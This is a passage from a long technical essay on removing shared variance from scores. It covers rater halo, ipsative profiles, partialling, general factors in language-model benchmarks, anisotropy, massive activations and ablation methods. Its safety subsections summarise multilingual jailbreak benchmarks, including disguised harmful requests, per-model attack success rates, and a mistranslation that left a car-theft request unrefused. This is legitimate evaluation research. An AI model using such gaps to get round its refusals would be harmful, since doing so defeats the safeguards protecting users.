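In the middle column, the regression gives the overall rating a negative weight and does exactly what partialling does. In the right-hand column, it gives both ratings the same positive weight, while partialling discards two thirds of the communication rating's predictive value. Using the 1980 method amounts to assuming, without checking, that the middle column applies.

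The regression requires somebody to collect the call scores, but an employer who had a good criterion for every quality and every employee would hardly need the managers' ratings. In practice the criterion would have to come from a smaller sample, and the weights would apply to other managers' ratings only if those managers formed their impressions in much the same way.

### Measuring true halo and halo error separately

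In a laboratory, researchers can know how the qualities truly correlate because they choose the performances. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) showed people sets of videotaped performances that varied widely in true halo and had people rate them either immediately or after a delay. True halo had only a small effect on the correlations among the ratings, and only extreme differences between the sets produced reliable differences in the ratings. The ratings overstated the true correlations only when the true correlations were small.

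That result undermines the assumption that raters always inflate correlations, which the case for removing halo depends on. It also weakens the simplest defence of leaving halo alone, which is that observed correlations are high because the real ones are high.

Researchers also used the same label, such as halo, for different statistics, as Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) complained in the year of the partialling proposal. One common index of halo is the average correlation between qualities across employees, and another is how little an employee's scores vary from one quality to the next. The two indices can disagree completely. If a manager scores everyone exactly two points lower on communication than on planning, the correlation is perfect, which suggests extreme halo, but each employee's two scores are well apart, which suggests very little.

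Twelve years later, Balzer and Sulsky (1992) found in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* that halo still had no agreed definition and that the different measures of it were not strongly related to each other. The measures also weren't related to the accuracy or validity of the ratings, so an organisation that trained its managers to produce less halo could not be sure that their ratings had improved.

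Murphy, Jako and Anhalt then called for a moratorium on using halo indices as dependent measures in applied research, because nobody had resolved the confounding of true and illusory halo and the consequences of halo errors were often unclear. Their *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) describes what they took to be the dominant view for most of the century: halo error is common, has true and illusory components, inflates correlations because a general evaluation influences specific judgements, and is harmful and should be removed. They concluded that every major element of this view was wrong or problematic. They did not claim that halo error was imaginary, and they wanted further research to distinguish real errors from the mere appearance of halo.

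Halo, the influence of a general impression on a specific rating, can make that rating more valid. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of short admissions interviews, attributes this point to Murphy and colleagues. In their view, it happens whenever the impression is a valid preview of the specific evaluation, so controlling for halo sometimes does more harm than good. An interviewer who has seen a candidate handle one ethical dilemma has little evidence about the candidate's empathy. If empathy tends to accompany the other qualities on the form, the interviewer can sensibly let those qualities influence the empathy score.

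After the call for a moratorium, Solomonson and Lance (1997) re-examined both components in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*. They defined true halo as the actual correlations between dimensions of performance, and halo error as the effect of raters' general impressions on their ratings of specific qualities. Theorists at the time disagreed about whether halo error should increase or decrease as true halo increased. Solomonson and Lance found no relationship between the two, for individuals or for groups. They inferred that raters draw both on behaviour they remember and on a general impression, that these two processes are independent, and that the impression affects all the dimensions about equally.

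If they are right, a high observed correlation could come from a lot of true halo, a lot of halo error, or some of each, and estimating one component does not help estimate the other. Their finding also counts against partialling. The formula subtracts more when the specific ratings correlate more strongly with the overall one, and real relationships between the qualities can strengthen those correlations just as a biased impression can. So the formula may subtract the most from ratings of qualities that really are related.

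### Evidence from other raters

Ratings from a second manager can help distinguish office A from office B. Suppose each office adds a manager whose ratings follow the same pattern as the first's, and we correlate the first manager's planning scores with the second's communication scores. In office A, the correlation is still 0.64 because both managers' overall ratings reflect the same real performance. In office B, it drops to zero if the two managers' personal likings are unrelated. If half the variance of each overall rating came from performance and half from personal liking, the correlation would be 0.32. The size of the drop measures how much of the halo is peculiar to one rater.

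Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (*Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, 2005) pooled 90 years of studies that reported correlations among job performance ratings. They estimated that halo inflated these correlations by 33 per cent when supervisors did the rating and by 63 per cent when colleagues did. A true correlation of 0.50 would therefore appear as about 0.67 in supervisors' ratings and 0.82 in colleagues' ratings. After they controlled for halo and three other sources of measurement error, a general factor (a single latent variable that explains the positive correlations among the dimensions) still accounted for 60 per cent of the variance.

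Thorndike was therefore right that raters add a lot of correlation of their own. But on these figures, about three quarters of the correlation in supervisors' ratings is real, so removing all of it would discard three times as much true correlation as error.

Jackson and colleagues tried to separate all the main influences on ratings at once. In their first sample, 1,495 people rated 392 managers at a British manufacturing company on four dimensions. The raters were senior managers, colleagues, direct reports, other stakeholders and the managers themselves, with about two raters in each group except the last. General performance accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the individual ratings, and two kinds of difference between the rater groups each accounted for about 20 per cent. The tendency of particular managers to be better on some dimensions than others, whoever rated them,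 accounted for less than 1.3 per cent.

Their 20 per cent doesn't contradict the earlier 60 per cent, which was corrected for measurement error. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (2024) cites Viswesvaran and colleagues as putting the general factor's share of uncorrected correlations between raters at 27.4 per cent. In the earlier studies they reviewed, general performance accounted for 3.5 to 24 per cent of the variance. Jackson and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to designs that couldn't separate one influence from another. A study with only one supervisor per employee can't separate the view supervisors share from that supervisor's own opinion.

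The tiny share for specific dimensions is evidence against the idea that partialling would reveal a clean profile of strengths and weaknesses. In a company like this one, removing the general part would leave residuals that mostly reflect who did the rating, how they read particular items, and noise, so detailed feedback on an employee's planning might have very little to do with how well they plan.

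Research on personality ratings has found the opposite. Scores on the Big Five traits also tend to correlate with each other, and *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* (2009) used several raters per person to find out why. Raters agreed moderately on two broad personality factors, but the halo factor was mostly specific to each rater. Removing halo from personality ratings would therefore discard much less information that other raters could confirm. The correlations alone don't reveal this difference, because personality and job performance ratings both have them.

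### When raters agree and are wrong

Several raters can still share a bias. If both managers in office B like the same cheerful employees, their ratings will agree and charm will look like performance. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (2026) describes a study of ten nursing homes by Sheridan and colleagues in which independent raters agreed significantly, but their ratings still showed leniency and halo. The review concludes that high agreement may reflect shared bias, although it notes that the study is old and needs repeating in acute care.

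A criterion that doesn't come from raters avoids this problem. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* describes a study by Talamas and colleagues in which people judged university students' attractiveness, intelligence, conscientiousness and likely academic performance from photographs. Perceived attractiveness correlated highly with all the other judgements, but not with actual academic performance. Only perceived conscientiousness correlated with actual performance, and controlling for attractiveness made this correlation stronger. The students' results therefore showed that removing the shared component helped in this case, much as Thorndike would have expected.

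Researchers still partial shared variance out of ratings without such a criterion. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* (2021), people judged from photographs how psychopathic someone was. The researchers then regressed these ratings on ratings of the same faces for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness and masculinity. After this adjustment, differences between the faces accounted for only 5 per cent of the variance in ratings of one psychopathy factor and 7 per cent for the other. The drop may reflect halo effects, as the researchers concluded, but it would also appear if the raters had correctly seen two traits that go together, because being untrustworthy is a large part of what people mean by psychopathic.

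A difference in halo between groups of raters may come from the scoring instruments rather than the raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, first found that AI essay graders showed at least as much halo as trained human graders, but that comparison used different scoring instruments for the two groups. When both groups used the same instrument, no credible excess remained.

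## Person averages, general factors and the scoring of AI systems

Psychologists can remove what a set of scores has in common by partialling out an overall rating, subtracting each person's own average, subtracting the typical person's profile, or removing an estimated general factor. Researchers who score AI systems now use similar methods, with models in place of people and benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) in place of psychological tests.

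### A person's own average

A *profile* is one person's set of scores on several qualities. Cronbach and Gleser's *Assessing Similarity between Profiles* (1953) distinguished three parts of a profile. *Elevation* is the average of the person's scores, and *scatter* is how widely they spread around that average. *Shape* is the pattern of highs and lows that remains after equalising elevation and scatter across profiles.

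| | Planning | Communication | Technical skill | Average | Scores minus own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Carla | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | −1, 1, 0 |

Whether Ana resembles Ben or Carla depends on which parts count. The squared distance between two profiles splits into one term for each part:

D² = k(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r).

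Here k is the number of scores, m is a person's average, s is the square root of the summed squared deviations from it, and r is the correlation between the two profiles. The squared distance between Ana and Ben is 75, all of it from elevation, while the squared distance between Ana and Carla is 8, all of it from shape. But Ana's profile correlates at 1 with Ben's and at −1 with Carla's, because a correlation does not depend on elevation or scatter. *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), a set of workshop slides on matching people to a target profile, illustrates this with two profiles that correlate at 0.99 before and after equalising their elevation and scatter. An employer who matched applicants to an ideal profile by correlation would find Ana and Ben equally suitable. Layer normalisation likewise removes elevation and scatter from a model's vectors.

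Scores with the person's own average subtracted are called *ipsative*. They show how a person's qualities compare with each other, so Ben's +1 for planning means he plans better than he communicates. Ana also gets +1 although she scored five points higher, so ipsative scores can't be used to compare levels between people. Some questionnaires produce ipsative scores by design, for example by having people divide a fixed number of points among several statements. Everyone then has the same total, so the level is never recorded and can't be calculated later.

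Subtracting elevation makes sense if it only reflects how people use the scale, as when some people tick high numbers for everything. It also makes sense for a careers adviser who wants to know which kind of work suits Ben best, but an employer deciding whether to hire Ben or Ana needs the elevation.

### The typical profile

Suppose couples rate themselves on how kind, honest, reliable, moody and cruel they are. Nearly everyone scores high on the first three and low on the last two, so even two strangers will have similar profiles. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, therefore separates *normativeness*, how closely each person follows the typical profile, from *distinctive similarity*, how alike two people are in the ways they differ from it.

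*The Correlates of Similarity Estimates Are Often Misleadingly Positive* (Wood and Furr, 2016) describes the errors that result from ignoring this distinction. The typical profile is also desirable, and well-adjusted people tend to match it more closely, so they also resemble each other. A study could therefore find that similar couples are happier even if similarity did not make them happier.

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each person's profile is the typical pattern multiplied by some number, plus a personal pattern that varies just as much and is unrelated to anyone else's. Then no two people have anything distinctive in common.

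| How strongly the partners follow the typical pattern | Correlation of their profiles | After subtracting the typical profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.37 | −0.20 |

Subtracting the typical profile removes most of the false similarity. Some remains because people follow the typical profile to different degrees, but subtraction removes the same amount from everyone. Projecting the typical profile out of each person's scores would bring all four correlations to zero.

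The case for removing the shared component is unusually good in studies of couples, because the question is what a couple share beyond what any two people share. Researchers can measure that baseline by pairing people with strangers. They can also keep normativeness as a separate score, and should if they are studying adjustment, because it may be their best predictor.

### What a residual measures

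A *bifactor model* writes each test score as

x = a·g + b·s + e,

where g is a general factor behind all the tests, s is a group factor shared by a few of them, and e is what is left, including noise. For an arithmetic test, s might be shared with the other mathematics tests. The model usually assumes that g and s are uncorrelated, so a high s doesn't mean that someone is good at mathematics. It means that they are better at it than their general level would suggest, and someone who is poor at everything can still have a high s.

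The simple residual x − a·g mixes the group factor s with the noise. A bifactor model can separate them because s has to affect several tests.

Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006) argue in *The Perils of Partialling* that it is hard to know what a variable represents once related variables have been partialled out of it. Their examples come from research on aggression and psychopathy. Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, an angry response to provocation, from proactive aggression, a calculated way of getting something. The two often occur together. Partialling proactive aggression out of a reactive aggression score leaves a measure of how much reactive aggression people show compared with others who have the same level of proactive aggression. The questionnaire was not designed to measure that, and evidence that the original score is valid doesn't carry over to the new score.

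The residual is also noisier than the original score. If the two scores correlate at 0.7 and a fifth of the variance in each is noise, the residual keeps 51 per cent of the original variance, and about 58 per cent of that is noise. A researcher who finds that this residual predicts nothing may have learned little about reactive aggression. Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) returned to the subject in *The questionable practice of partialing*.

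People who want to rank models often keep only the shared part instead. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) proposes replacing average leaderboard scores with factor scores, which rank language models on what the benchmarks have in common and filter out the rest as noise. Federiakin also warns that any leftover correlations reflect common variance that the factors don't explain, and that interpreting them requires looking at what the tests contain.

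### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated language models as test-takers. The main analysis covers 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first principal component (PC1) accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the standardised scores. After Krakauer projected it out, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24.

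Krakauer concludes that, once the general factor is removed, greater capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another. But the correlation of −0.24 between the residuals is about what one would get whether or not models face any trade-off. The general factor (PC1) gave the five benchmarks almost equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46. Projecting out a direction with exactly equal weights is the same as subtracting each model's own average from its scores, which makes the residuals ipsative, meaning they sum to zero for each model. If five such residuals have equal variance, their correlations must average −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, by the same identity that makes centred vectors point away from each other on average.

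The same problem affects Krakauer's comparison of models released from March 2023 to March 2024 with models released in the following six months. Four of the six correlations among four benchmarks were negative in both periods, which Krakauer took as evidence of a real trade-off. With four benchmarks, the arithmetic pulls the average correlation towards −0.33, so negative signs should recur even without one.

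The individual correlations are more informative than their average. If no benchmarks had anything special in common, each correlation would be near −0.25, and with 19 independent models it would usually fall between about −0.63 and 0.23. MATH and GPQA correlate at 0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, both above that range. GPQA correlates at −0.80 with GSM8K and −0.68 with HumanEval, both below it. So models seem to differ in whether they are relatively better at hard reasoning or at more routine execution. The negative correlation between GSM8K and GPQA also appeared in both periods (−0.74 and −0.77), although each period had only seven models.

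This evidence is limited too, because many of the 19 models come from the same few developers and so aren't independent. Models also approached the maximum score on different benchmarks at different times, which could separate easier tests from harder ones even if both require the same kind of thinking.

Krakauer tested for a second factor by comparing the eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component explains, with those from randomly shuffled scores. The second eigenvalue was 0.35, far below the required 1.48. The eigenvalues for five benchmarks add up to about 5, and PC1's was 4.50, which left about 0.5 for the other four components combined. None of them could have passed, so the result is no evidence that a second factor is absent.

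Krakauer also tried removing the trend over time instead of PC1, by subtracting the score that each model's release date would predict.

| Benchmarks | Correlation after projecting out PC1 | Correlation after removing the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | 0.47 |
| Average of all ten pairs | −0.24 | 0.71 |

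Release dates aren't calculated from the scores, so removing their effect doesn't force any correlation to be negative. All ten correlations stayed positive. Models that did well for their date on GSM8K also tended to do well for their date on GPQA, which is evidence against a trade-off in absolute ability. The middle column shows which relative strengths go together in models of the same overall level, while the right-hand column shows whether models that do well for their date on one benchmark also do so on others.

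Model size is another variable that doesn't come from the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Removing the variation predicted by the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Size explains part of the general factor, but most of it remains. Subtracting each model's own average instead would have made the correlations average about −0.06, however strong the general factor was.

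Kearns regards the dominant factor as largely a stand-in for size and proposes a model in which size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explained. In the new model, the two largest accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. But the new model also transforms the scores to allow for a curved relationship between capability and performance. A version with the transformed scores but no size term split the variance almost identically, at 41 and 37 per cent. So the transformation, rather than the size term, apparently broke up the dominant factor.

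The extra ability of a larger model is real, so someone choosing a model for a difficult task has no reason to remove the effect of size. But someone comparing training methods may want to remove it, to see which method gets the most from a given number of parameters.

### One factor behind refusals

Safety tests can have a general factor too, if models that refuse one kind of harmful request also tend to refuse others. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, looked for one in 61 model configurations. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts covering 18 categories of harm, and collected ten responses to each prompt in each of ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat safety as a single dimension. On another set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call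 borderline.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. Correlations across models can't establish this, for the same reason that correlations among ratings couldn't settle the halo dispute. If developers who train hard against requests about weapons also train hard against requests about fraud, refusals of the two will correlate even if each model handles them separately. Experiments inside individual models provide better evidence, and they cite work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that traced refusal to a single direction.

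The sample is also less varied than it looks, because the 61 configurations come from 16 models, most of them run with four sampling settings. Configurations of xAI's Grok gave unsafe responses 5.3 to 28.1 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 to 6.6 per cent for the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations. A few unusual members can create a dominant component, as the vector *d* did in the earlier example, so the ratio is worth recalculating without Grok.

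Zhang and colleagues checked what remained after removing the general factor. The residuals correlated at 0.027 on average for prompts in the same category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories. Removing the factor arithmetically pushes the average correlation below zero, but with hundreds of prompts this effect is tiny, so these values suggest that little common structure was left. There was no similar evidence for the five benchmarks.

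A single factor still doesn't mean that one score is enough. The share of safe responses ranged from 86.5 per cent for child abuse to 97.8 per cent for requests for personal information. A correlation measures how models differ after subtracting the average result on each test. If every model had the same weakness, subtracting the average would remove it, and a factor analysis would not detect it.

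The variation that a general factor leaves out can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues estimated the chance of a safe response from the AI model's overall safety, the difficulty of the prompt, the difficulty of the language, and a gap specific to each combination of prompt and language. The largest gaps led them to serious mistranslations, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which gives no reason for refusal. Including the gaps also improved predictions of held-out responses, raising the score from 0.888 to 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

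### Removing model and language averages

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models in the languages of ten countries. Of the benchmark's 5,500 test cases, 4,500 are disguised harmful requests with local content, such as fraud involving South Korean housing deposits. The other 1,000 test whether the model notices a cultural mistake hidden in an ordinary task, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. They also gave every model 500 questions in each language from Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, to see whether general ability explained the results.

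This produced 100 combinations of model and language. Choi and colleagues calculated the correlations first on the raw scores and then after removing both the model's average and the language's average. For a score y, this means replacing it with

y − (model's average) − (language's average) + (overall average).

Subtracting the model's average removes its elevation, and subtracting the language's average removes the typical profile.

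| Correlation of general ability with | Raw scores | Model and language averages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attacks | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.23 |

The raw correlations measure how well a model's Global-MMLU score in a language predicts whether attacks will fail and whether the model will notice cultural mistakes in that language. The score predicts the first moderately well and the second very well. The adjusted correlations measure whether a model is also unusually safe or culturally aware in a language when it scores higher there than one would expect from its results in other languages and other models' results in that language. There is apparently no such relationship for attacks, and only a weak one for cultural sensitivity.

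The adjustment removed every difference between the models' averages, so the −0.03 doesn't show whether more capable models are safer. The −0.47 comes from only ten models, and two of them failed against most of the attacks (Mistral Large 3 against 98.8 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick against 92.0 per cent), so it doesn't show that ability makes models safer. Results in this sample depend heavily on which models are included. Attack success and cultural sensitivity correlate at −0.74 across all ten, but the correlation weakens to −0.27 without the three models whose weights are publicly available.

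Someone choosing among these models for use in India should keep the model averages, since they contain most of what distinguishes a safe choice from an unsafe one. The adjusted correlations are more useful for judging whether improving a model's Hindi would make it safer in Hindi, although only an experiment could settle that. Languages clearly differ in more than the models' ability. Korean had the lowest average score on Global-MMLU, but the second-highest cultural sensitivity and the second-highest rate of successful attacks.

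Noise may explain part of the drop in both correlations. A score of 86 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the average scores for the nine languages other than English span only 3.3 points. Much of the variation in measured ability that remains after the averages are removed could therefore be chance, which would move both correlations towards zero. The true correlation with cultural sensitivity may be stronger than 0.23, and the −0.03 is only weak evidence that ability in a language is unrelated to resistance to attacks in it.

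## The average activation and the extreme values behind it

Subtracting the average from a model's activations removes part of the vectors that later layers compute with, often the largest part.

### How large the average is

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tracks the 1,000 most common vocabulary items through GPT-2. The paper represents each item by the average of its vectors over all its occurrences in up to two million tokens of web text. It then compares the length of the overall average vector with a typical item's distance from that average.

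| Layers completed | Length of the average | Typical distance from it | Distance divided by length | Implied cosine between two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The implied cosine in the last column is 1/(1 + q²), where q is the value in the fourth column. This formula assumes that items differ from the average in unrelated directions. The cosine is also roughly the average's share of a vector's squared length, so the average makes up about 60 per cent of the squared length halfway through GPT-2 and about 92 per cent at the end. Individual occurrences of a word also vary with context, which adds scatter that these figures don't include.

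Most of this average comes from GPT-2's blocks rather than the embedding table, since the average's length is 2.4 before the first layer and 34.8 after it. The change is more striking in Google's Gemma-2. At the start, an item's distance from the average is about three times the average's length, which implies a cosine of 0.10 between two items. By the last layer, the implied cosine is 0.70.

### From defect to by-product of learning

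Vectors are *anisotropic* when they cluster in a narrow cone instead of spreading out evenly. Mu and Viswanath treated this as a defect of word vectors and corrected it by subtracting the mean and the leading components before comparing the vectors. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), Ethayarajh found in 2019 that the context-dependent vectors of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 are also anisotropic.

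Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few entries dominate similarity measures but matter little to behaviour. This is a better argument for removing those entries than a low similarity score, because it is based on how the model uses them. But it doesn't extend to the whole average. Tuomi found that removing the mean direction from a single layer of Phi-2 clearly changed the predictions.

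Since then, researchers have become less sure that anisotropy is a defect. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review the reasons in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. Some early conclusions relied on fragile measures. A perfectly even spread can conflict with the grouping of similar items that a classifier needs, and self-attention may produce anisotropy whatever the training objective. In their own experiments, they extracted a few main directions from models' activations during training. The training gradients were unusually large along these directions compared with the same number of control directions, which suggests that learning itself amplifies them.

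Centring remains standard for comparing vectors. Shravan centred the embedding tables of six language models before looking up the nearest neighbours of words such as "run". The nearest neighbours were spelling variants such as "Run" rather than related words such as "running". Centring is reasonable here because the lookup only compares rows of a table with each other.

### The life of a massive activation

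According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, the entries that hold massive activations also underlie the anisotropy that Mu and Viswanath aimed to correct. Sun and colleagues traced these activations through Llama and Qwen models, from the block that writes them to the blocks that cancel them.

In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the fourteenth block writes them. It is an MLP block of a kind that computes two lists of hidden values from its input and multiplies them together, entry by entry. Sun and colleagues worked out the details for Llama 2 7B, where each extreme output entry is approximately

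λ(s·x)².

Here x is the block's normalised input, s is a fixed unit vector, and λ is a very large number. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. The extreme entries all have nearly the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

Few tokens line up with s, but the first token of a text almost always does. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards s. In the seven models tested, more than 98 per cent of vocabulary items produced massive activations when they came first, but rarely did so in other positions. Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations, because in some early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

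The residual stream then carries the extreme values forward. Later blocks add to the same entries, but typically in amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values hardly change for most of the network.

Before each block, normalisation turns the vector into something close to a constant. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, of which two are 1,000 and 500 and the rest are around 1 in size. RMSNorm divides by the vector's length and multiplies by 64, the square root of 4,096. The two large entries become about 57 and 29, and the others shrink to about 0.06. If another token has 1,200 and 600 in the same places, those entries also become about 57 and 29, even if all its other entries are different. The next block receives almost the same vector from both tokens, which is why Sun and colleagues call it an implicit parameter.

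Making the extreme values larger should then have little effect. When Sun and colleagues trained a model without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the attention patterns that depend on it became no stronger.

*Attention sinks* are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token is often one. Its normalised vector is nearly constant, so its key is too, and in many heads the queries from other tokens match this key better than the keys of ordinary words. The first position receives about 40 per cent of all attention in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, 49 per cent in Qwen-3-14B and 65 per cent in two Llama models, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*.

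An attention sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one. When a head has no relevant information to retrieve, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks work as a learned gate that lets some heads attend mainly to nearby words.

Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the massive activations by writing values of the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, these are blocks 70 and 72. A researcher who examined only the final activations would therefore miss a vector that had shaped attention in most of the preceding layers.

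In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that massive activations emerge in one layer and then keep nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. They consider this rigidity a drawback because it makes attention less responsive to context. Masking some of the entries that feed the attention blocks raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's scores on five benchmarks slightly, by 0.09 to 0.85 percentage points. Shi and colleagues recommend weakening attention sinks rather than eliminating them, because the model seems to use them.

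### Models trained without them

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, changing the design or training each time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
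| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each entry in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, controlled by the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on predictions with a long context made sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. The gates suppressed both sinks and massive activations. A gate that did not depend on the input left the sink ratio at 41.3 per cent, which supports the idea that sinks substitute for an input-dependent gate. None of the changes in the table made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

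The redesigned models learned to work without massive activations, but a standard model's weights have adapted to their presence, so the redesign doesn't show that one can safely delete massive activations from an existing model. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that disturbing the weights tied to massive activations makes performance collapse. Similar perplexity also doesn't guarantee that the redesigned models behave the same way as standard ones on any particular task.

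### Centring against a survey

Robbani's study of Mistral-7B is an unusually good test of centring because it compares the model's vectors with real survey answers. It covers 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how far apart their answers were in Pew Research Center surveys. He also measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the model's vectors for prompts describing the two groups. He then correlated the two sets of distances.

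The model's vectors were almost parallel. The length of their mean was 95 per cent of their average length, and half of all pairs had a cosine distance below about 0.10. Centring raised the pooled correlation in every layer, and the remaining variance was spread over several components, both of which are usual signs that centring worked well. But the results for layer 17 look different when the types of group are separated.

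| Groups compared | Correlation with survey, raw | Correlation with survey, centred |
|---|---|---|
| All types pooled | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

As explained earlier, the pooled gain reflects differences in scale between the types, so Robbani declined to use centring.

One possible reason for the losses within each type is that centring changes what cosine distance measures. Suppose a mildly conservative group has the vector (10, 1), a strongly conservative group (10, 3) and a mildly liberal group (10, −1), and the mean of all the groups in the study is (10, 0). The raw cosine distance is about 0.02 between the two conservative groups, about 0.02 between the two mild groups, and about 0.08 between the strongly conservative and liberal groups. After centring, the distance between the two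 conservative groups is zero because they point in the same direction, and each is at distance 2 from the liberal group. Before centring, the large shared first entry made cosine distance sensitive to how extreme each group was, which presumably matters for predicting survey answers.

Using single attention heads instead of the residual stream helped more than centring. For groups defined by religion and party, the best head reached a correlation of 0.44 and the residual stream reached 0.17, both corrected for picking the best of many locations. Random projections of the stream to the size of a head reached only 0.18, so the head's advantage didn't come from its smaller size.

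Even an accurate map of the groups doesn't show that the model uses it. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. Robbani also copied the outputs of all 32 heads in layer 11 from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. After correction for multiple tests, this had a clear effect only for groups defined by race and ideology, and the model's map of those groups was among the least accurate.

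### What to put in a component's place

The value that replaces a component's output in an ablation determines whether the component gets credit for its average output. Researchers can replace the output with zero, the component's mean output, its output on another input (*resampled ablation*), or the constant that harms the model's performance least on average (*optimal ablation*).

Suppose a model's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, the intact model is always right, and we measure error as the squared distance from the right answer. If a head's output has mean m and variance v, zero ablation of that head causes an average error of m² + v, mean ablation causes v, and resampled ablation causes 2v. Optimal ablation replaces the output with the constant that minimizes the error, which here is the mean, so it also causes an average error of v.

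| What the head writes | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 or 1, equally often | 13 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The head that always writes 2 is useful, since the model would be wrong on every input without it. Zero ablation detects this usefulness, but gives the head the same score as a head that distinguishes between inputs. The other methods give the constant head a score of zero.

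Real models aren't simple sums, so these formulas don't hold exactly, and the best constant may not be the mean. But the result for the constant head holds in any model. Mean and resampled ablation replace the head's output with an identical value, so both must give a score of zero. Optimal ablation can't show any harm either, because the original value is always one of the available constants.

A researcher can ignore such a head when explaining why a model treats two inputs differently, but not when working out which components the model depends on or before deleting the head to save computation.

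Zero ablation may give later blocks an input they have never received from that head, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of anything useful. Mean ablation can have the same problem because, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out, a mean can be an activation that no input produces. For example, a head that writes 2 or −2 never writes its mean of 0. Resampling avoids this for the component itself, but the resampled activation may still form an unfamiliar combination with the rest of the model's activations.

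The effect of mean ablation also depends on which outputs are averaged, and it can either remove a massive activation or leave it nearly unchanged. Suppose an entry is 1,000 at the first of 512 tokens and near zero at the others. Its mean over all positions is about 2, so inserting that mean at the first token removes the massive activation almost as thoroughly as inserting zero. The mean over first tokens only is close to 1,000, so inserting it changes very little.

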